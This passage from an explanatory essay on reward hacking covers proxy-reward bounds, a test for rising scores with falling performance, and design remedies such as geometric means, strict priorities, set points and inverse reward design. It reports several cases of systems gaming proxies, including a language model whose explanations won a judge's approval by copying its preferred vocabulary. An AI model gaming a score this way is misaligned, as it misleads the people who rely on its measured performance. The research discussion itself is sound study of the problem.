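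This definition suits the survey craft, whose health index may have tracked returned data while engineers chose the repairs. But the definition relies on a reasonably good base policy. If the engineers had usually neglected transmitters too, a controller that did the same would not count as hacking the index.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²))

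ΔR and ΔP are the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the controller's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1. The true reward then improves by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1, but if χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

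The bound suggests subtracting from the proxy a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward in three simulations; values closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
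| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone was much worse than the base policy in all three cases. Adding the penalty turned each loss into a gain, though only a small one for the pandemic. These results use the best penalty strength tested, as judged by the true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

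The type of penalty also mattered. In the insulin simulation, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. Penalising only unusual doses did not improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses can each look normal and still push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The successful penalty also took into account the patient's resulting glucose levels.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the original penalty gives a weak guarantee. They work out the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and train the controller to maximise that worst-case reward. In the example with χ² = 1, their bound guarantees an improvement of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

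Neither bound applies if the controller reaches situations that the base policy never does. If no earlier craft had lost its transmitter, a strong correlation on past missions would be no evidence of how the index behaves when a transmitter fails.

The two definitions are closer than they first appear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best for the repaired proxy. The question is then whether optimising the proxy leaves the system worse off than following the reference policy would, which is essentially what Laidlaw and colleagues ask.

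### Testing for a rising score and falling performance

An operator usually cannot check these theorems' conditions on a working system. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a warning sign that needs only two measurements at each of two stages of optimisation. The controller has over-optimised if

score(t + 1) > score(t) and performance(t + 1) < performance(t)

A study has to measure performance independently of the score, such as through expert review or separately written tests. Wahi cautions that these can be wrong too, so the study should state what its independent measure covers. Both stages should also use the same kinds of task, since harder tasks alone could lower performance.

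Wahi illustrates the pattern with a small calculated example. A program generates several candidate answers and keeps the one that a flawed scorer likes best. There are five possible answers, and the scorer overrates two that are rare and poor. Wahi's probabilities give these averages:

| Candidates generated | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
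| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Going from 8 candidates to 64 triggers the warning. However, someone who compared only 1 candidate with 64 would see the score triple and quality improve slightly, but miss that quality had nearly halved since its peak. The test therefore works best with frequent measurements.

The mathematics model trained on three equally weighted rewards showed the warning sign when its total reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy was one of the three rewards, so it was a separate measure but not fully independent of the total.

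Wahi acknowledges that the test misses some failures, including flaws that a system exploits from the start. In one production system, the share of a language model's explanations that a judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because a change to the model's instructions copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same, so the test would not have detected the problem.

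It would also miss the original survey craft, which returns no data before or after the four minor repairs, so its performance does not fall as the health index rises. To catch that failure, an operator would also have to investigate whenever the index rises without an increase in data.

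## Design remedies and their costs

An operator who notices that the index has risen without any new data can intervene, but by then the controller has already used its repair time. Designers would rather build a controller that chooses the right repair from the start. They can change how the index combines its parts, rank the purpose above health, stop rewarding health above a set level, keep several objectives separate, or treat the index as incomplete evidence of what they want. Support for these remedies comes from calculations, simulations and small benchmark tests, not from deployed systems.

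### Changing how the parts are combined

The simplest remedy is to keep a single score and change its formula. On the survey craft, a weighted sum favours the transmitter once its weighting is more than twice that of a minor part. That threshold changes with repair times and other faults, so a designer may prefer a formula that needs no special weights and limits how far healthy parts can make up for a failed one.

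One such formula is the minimum, which rates the craft by its worst part. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n condition scores and takes the nth root:

H = (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ)^(1/n)

The minimum and the geometric mean of the parts' scores are both 0 whenever any part is at 0. If the controller repairs the transmitter, four parts are at 0.5 and six at 1, so the minimum is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.5^(4/10), or about 0.76. If it makes the four minor repairs instead, both measures stay at 0 because the transmitter is still at 0. A controller that maximises either measure therefore repairs the transmitter.

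But if the transmitter cannot be repaired, both scores stay at 0 whatever the controller does. The controller then has no incentive to fix a camera or protect the battery, even if another vehicle could later collect the stored pictures.

Giving dead parts a small floor score restores some guidance. With a floor of 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.48 before any repair, 0.63 after the minor repairs and 0.76 after the transmitter repair. The transmitter repair raises the mean more only if the floor is below 0.0625 (0.5⁴), because the four minor repairs each double a part's score and together count as much as a sixteenfold improvement in one part. If the transmitter scored 0.1 and was too faint to hear, a system maximising the mean would choose the minor repairs, which would give 0.79, over the transmitter repair, which would give 0.76.

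The minimum would still favour the faint transmitter, but it ignores everything except the worst part. Once the transmitter works, fixing three of the four minor parts leaves the score at 0.5, so a controller learning by trial and error gets no credit for partial progress. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that designers can build smooth versions of almost any such rule. Reversing a sign in its smooth maximum gives a smooth minimum:

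H = Σ hᵢe^(−αhᵢ) / Σ e^(−αhᵢ)

This is an average that gives extra weight to parts in poor condition. A larger α brings it closer to the true minimum. The table shows each formula applied to the survey craft.

| Formula | No repair | Transmitter repaired | Minor parts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average, transmitter counts three times | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
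| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Smooth minimum, α = 2 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Smooth minimum, α = 10 | 0.013 | 0.505 | 0.0004 |

With α = 2, the controller repairs the transmitter if it can and the minor parts if it can't. With α = 10, it also repairs the transmitter if it can, but if the transmitter is beyond repair, fixing the minor parts lowers the score, so the controller would leave them broken. The score falls because parts at 0.5 have enough weight to lift the average slightly above 0, and they lose nearly all of that weight once they are repaired. A designer might not notice this without testing the case where the transmitter can't be repaired.

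Formulas that give the most weight to the worst part also make bad data more harmful. At the TenneT substation with many suspect zeros, taking the minimum would give the whole site a score of 0.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that a controller that judges each action by its worst effect on dozens of objectives would usually do nothing, because almost every action makes something slightly worse. If an action had an independent 5% chance of harming each of 40 objectives, it would leave all of them unharmed only 13% of the time.

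The experiment with medical checklists is the most direct test of changing how criteria are combined. Grouping the criteria undid only part of the damage.

### Purpose first, health within limits

A designer can also rank the objectives. In lexicographic optimisation, the controller compares plans on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Suppose the survey craft's first objective is the amount of data it returns and its second is the health index. The controller repairs the transmitter, because only that plan returns any data. If the transmitter is beyond repair, no plan returns data, so the controller uses the health index to break the tie and chooses the minor repairs, whereas the minimum would give it no basis for choosing.

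The weakness of ranking objectives strictly is that the smallest gain in the first outweighs any loss in the second. A plan that returned one extra picture but ruined the battery would rank above one that preserved it. When the first objective is finely measured, plans almost never tie on it, so health would hardly count. Designers can deal with this by counting the first objective only up to a threshold, or by setting limits on health that no plan may break.

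Model predictive control is a common way to enforce such limits. The controller uses a model of the machine to predict the results of different sequences of actions over a short period. It discards the sequences that break a limit and chooses the best one left. Then it carries out only the first action, takes new measurements and plans again.

The effect of a limit depends on where it is set. *An Approach to Prognostic Decision Making in the Aerospace Domain* (Balaban, Alonso and Goebel) separates the fault threshold, where a reading stops being nominal, from the failure threshold, where the system breaks a constraint. A limit just under the damage point of 80°C would let the rover with the overheating motor finish its climb with pauses, while a limit at the nominal 20°C would make it behave as it did under the old health manager.

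Many designers discourage poor health with a soft penalty instead of forbidding it with a hard limit. Oh, Lee and colleagues explain in *Resilient-based Control Reconfiguration of Autonomous Systems* that hard limits on a system's state are difficult to handle in model predictive control, especially at the end of the planned period. They took the requirement that a vehicle's remaining capability must exceed what its mission needs, turned it into a penalty, and added that penalty, multiplied by a weight ρ, to the penalty for missing the target.

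They tested the method on a simulated hovercraft with two thrust fans, which had to reach a point about 113 metres away. After 50 seconds the right motor developed a fault that grew worse the more the controller used it. The ordinary controller kept driving the faulty motor to hold its heading, and the motor failed at 75.5 seconds. The new controller relied on the healthy motor. It let the craft swing round until it faced backwards, reversed the thrust to bring it round again, and repeated this until it arrived. The size of ρ made a large difference:

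| ρ | Greatest possible distance | Arrival at the target | Motor failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103.5 m | Never | None |
| 100 | 143.4 m | 422 s | 480.5 s |
| 200 | 194.4 m | 527 s | 482.5 s |

A health penalty helped here, since the craft fell short of the target without one. But raising the penalty ρ from 100 to 200 added 51 metres of range that this mission did not need and delayed arrival by 105 seconds, until after the motor had failed. With a 450-second deadline, the heavier penalty would have made the mission fail. A hard requirement for enough range to reach the target would not reward the surplus.

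Oh and colleagues say the choice of weights depends heavily on the designer's experience. Their results cover one simulated fault and three settings. The greatest distance at ρ = 200 is longer than the 177.6 metres they report for a healthy craft, so the exact figures may depend a good deal on how each controller drives.

A designer who needs a single number can come close to strict priority by capping the lesser term. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. The reward adds up to 0.25 for progress in finding documents to a score between 0 and 1 for the answer itself, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The bonus can still reverse the order of answers whose scores are closer. An answer that scores 0.5 with no retrieval credit totals 0.5, while one that scores 0.3 with full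 credit totals 0.55. The researchers tried several caps on 3,840 saved attempts to see how often such reversals would occur, and used the results to choose the cap before training.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls it "boundary trading" when a system treats an absolute limit as a weight that other gains can offset. The paper argues that this fault is predictable in systems built on optimisation, and that such systems cannot respond to norms at all. The second claim seems too strong for a controller that discards every plan it predicts will break a limit before comparing the rest, because no gain elsewhere can restore a discarded plan. Such a controller can still break the limit by accident if its predictions are wrong.

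A hard limit can prevent only the harm that its metric captures. For example, the no-regression rule for cloud repairs allows any harm that its severity score misses.

Limits can also fail because no plan satisfies all of them. Balaban and colleagues propose letting the system change its constraints when it cannot otherwise meet its goals. One of their motivating examples is United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, on which fragments of a broken engine disabled the hydraulic controls. The crew steered towards an emergency landing by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. A controller restricted to the normal use of each part might have found no plan. But a controller that can relax its own limits needs a rule for which ones it may relax, and someone has to get that ranking right too.

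### Rewarding a need only up to a set point

With a hard limit, a part just inside the limit scores the same as a perfect one. A set-point objective instead applies a penalty that grows as a measurement moves away from a target the designer chooses. Biologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis, as when a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. If a battery's charge has a set point below full, the controller gets no reward for filling the battery.

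For the lunar rover that recharged to full, much depends on the set point. At 1,000 Wh it would leave after two hours, just in time to be certain of arriving, but at 1,100 Wh it would run out of power on the final drive if it had to repeat the science task. To choose the right set point, a designer would already need to have worked through the journey, including the time of sunset.

For quantities without a natural target, such as the amount of data returned, designers can use diminishing returns, so that each further gain counts for less. Smith and colleagues combine this with a heavy penalty for losses. Their most successful function, SFELLA, converts each objective's value x as follows before adding up the results:

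f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

An objective at +3 contributes 1.4, while one at −3 subtracts 19.1. It would take 14 objectives at +3 to make up for one at −3, whereas one would be enough in a plain sum. Gains can still offset a loss, but the number needed rises quickly as the loss grows.

They tested SFELLA in four small simulated grid worlds, each with a task for a controller to finish and some damage to avoid. In one, the shortest route to the goal takes six moves but leaves doors open, with a penalty of 10 for each. The best route takes eight moves and closes the doors on the way, while walking around them takes ten. On three of the four tasks, SFELLA learned faster than a method with a strict safety threshold, according to a later version of the study. Each world had only two objectives, so these are modest tests of a method that its designers hope will balance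 dozens.

The function is also sensitive to units. An objective at −0.3 subtracts 0.35. If the designer measures the same loss in units ten times smaller, the objective becomes −3 and subtracts 19.1, about 55 times as much. In a plain sum, it would subtract only ten times as much. Choosing a scale therefore also sets a weight. Smith and colleagues include a scaling factor for each objective, but they left these factors at 1.

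Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to set points when the rules of a simulation require it. They ran two models on several simple text-based tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task. At each step the model read the current measurements and its last reward, then chose how much to consume or harvest. The rewards were correctly designed. They fell when a bounded quantity went too high or too low, and they showed diminishing returns in the tasks that included them.

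Both models mostly held a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well but then drove one far beyond its target, and sometimes stopped correcting the other. One model consumed more at every step than at the step before. In a task with two unlimited goals and diminishing returns, both models frequently pursued one goal and ignored the other. An explicit hint about balancing the goals improved the results considerably, although some trials still failed.

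This shows that describing a set-point objective to a language model, and rewarding it accordingly within a conversation, does not ensure that the model will follow it. It is weak evidence about models trained on such objectives, because neither model was trained on these tasks. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest two explanations for the failures but test neither. One is that developers train language models on linear sums, which make focusing on one goal a reasonable strategy. The other is that the models may copy their own recent actions. They did most of the work at an event in early 2025, and newer models may do better.

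The study reports no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averaging across trials hides the failures, partly because a model may pursue one goal in one trial and the other in the next, which makes the average look balanced. Compensation between goals can therefore distort the evaluation of a controller as well as the controller's own decisions.

### Keeping objectives separate

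All the formulas so far produce one number or one fixed ranking. A designer can instead have the controller report how each plan does on every objective, without choosing among them. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto set.

If the survey craft's two objectives are returned data and the health index, repairing the transmitter returns data and gives an index of 80%, while the minor repairs return no data and give an index of 90%. Neither option dominates the other, so both are in the Pareto set. An engineer who saw both would immediately choose to repair the transmitter, but the craft cannot send the options to anyone while its transmitter is dead.

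The Pareto set also becomes less helpful as objectives are added. If two plans are ranked at random on each of two objectives, one plan beats the other on both half the time. With ten objectives, one plan beats the other on all ten in only about one in 500 pairs, so the Pareto set excludes almost nothing.

Researchers disagree about whether artificial agents need separate objectives. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a single number could account for intelligence in general. According to a reply by Vamplew and others, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Silver and colleagues hold that one reward can express weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They prefer this more general approach to methods with several objectives, which they see as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and others answer that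 a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that relying on one brings an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour even where it works.

Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer, because some objectives can't be expressed by a reward based only on the current state and action. Suppose a craft can survey one of two sites on each mission, and each site interests a different group of scientists. The designer wants to maximise the expected data of whichever group gets less. Always choosing one site leaves the other group with nothing, while tossing a coin gives each group half. But if each site earns a fixed number of points, the coin toss earns the average of the two, so no such reward can make it score higher than both fixed choices. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* studies objectives of this kind.

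A defender of single rewards could give the craft a record of its earlier missions and extra points for visiting the neglected site. This would work, but the designer would have to notice the problem and build the solution into the reward.

In practice the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, because a controller has to settle on one action. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends agents with several objectives to handle safety, ethical and legal limits, and says that such an agent chooses by combining its expected reward and its measure of risk through a utility function. In some earlier work it cites, the measure of risk is the probability of entering an error state. The unified utility proposed for rovers does something similar. Separate objectives also let designers use a formula other than a weighted sum and change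 it after training without retraining the agent. This is useful when priorities change, but it makes little difference for the survey craft, whose designers knew the right priority before launch.

### Treating the index as evidence

A designer usually writes a health index with certain situations in mind. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and others proposed inverse reward design, a method that takes this into account. The controller treats the objective it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted. For each of many possible true objectives, it estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this index, given the conditions in which the designer tested it.

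Suppose the survey craft's engineers tested the equally weighted index only on missions where the transmitter worked. They might have meant that every part matters equally, or that the craft's health matters only while it can send data. Both versions would have led to the same behaviour in those tests, so the index is no evidence of which one they meant.

| Plan | If all parts matter equally | If a silent craft is worthless |
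|---|---|---|
| Repair the transmitter | 80 | 80 |
| Repair the four minor parts | 90 | 0 |

If a controller assigns probability p to the second reading, the minor repairs have an expected value of 90(1 − p). Repairing the transmitter is the better choice whenever p is above one in nine. If the transmitter cannot be repaired, the minor repairs are better than doing nothing under the first reading and no worse under the second, so the controller still has something useful to do.

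Hadfield-Menell and others tested a cautious version, in which the controller plans for the worst plausible reading of its objective. In their simulation, a robot encountered lava, a terrain its designer had not considered. A robot that took the designer's reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious one mostly avoided it. The drawback is that a cautious controller may treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous, including a useful shortcut. The method also needs a sensible list of possible objectives. If nothing on the list links the transmitter to the value of the mission, the controller will confidently choose the minor repairs.

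People can also use the index as evidence, provided they judge success by an outcome measure that the controller isn't trained on. Japan's Hayabusa spacecraft, the first to return samples from an asteroid, had such a measure for the whole mission. Balaban and colleagues reproduce the mission team's pre-launch list of goals, which runs from 50 points for operating the ion engines to 500 for obtaining samples to analyse. No goal awards points for nominal readings. On the way, a solar flare damaged the solar cells and two of the reaction wheels failed. These faults would have lowered any health index, but they didn't reduce the points available for bringing back a sample.

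The doctors' criteria in the medical checklist experiments were a similar safeguard, because the researchers kept them out of the reward. Such a measure becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose among many versions of a controller, because the selection also favours versions that benefit from the measure's errors. Developers would need to reserve unused tests for the final decision.

Outcome measures can also arrive too late. Requests to an online service succeed or fail within seconds, so an operator can check hundreds of them after each repair, but the effects of neglecting a bridge's columns may not appear for decades. For a single space mission, simulations can provide earlier results if the simulator includes the fault.

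### What the designer has to know

The remedies differ in the knowledge they require before the system starts work.

| Remedy | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|
| New weights | How much each part is worth, and how long repairs are likely to take |
| Minimum or geometric mean | Which parts to include, and that a reading of 0 can be trusted |
| Strict priority and limits | How actions affect the purpose, and where each part fails |
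| Set points | The right target and scale for each measurement |
| Separate objectives | Who will choose between plans, and when |
| Inverse reward design | Which situations the index was written for, and what else it might have meant |
| Separate outcome measure | What counts as success, and how to observe it in time |

For a craft with a dead transmitter, several of these remedies depend on the fact that a silent craft returns no data. An engineer who thinks of this can raise the transmitter's weight in the index, give data return strict priority, or add data return to the list of things the index might have been meant to represent. Strict priority is probably the best of these, because it does not depend on repair times and still gives guidance if the repair is impossible.

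An engineer who overlooks a vital part has fewer options. Using the lowest component score as the system's health score protects a vital part even if nobody has identified it as vital, as long as the part is on the list and its sensor works. An outcome measure can reveal a fault in a part that nobody listed, but only after someone has run the system, or a good simulation of it, and seen it fail.
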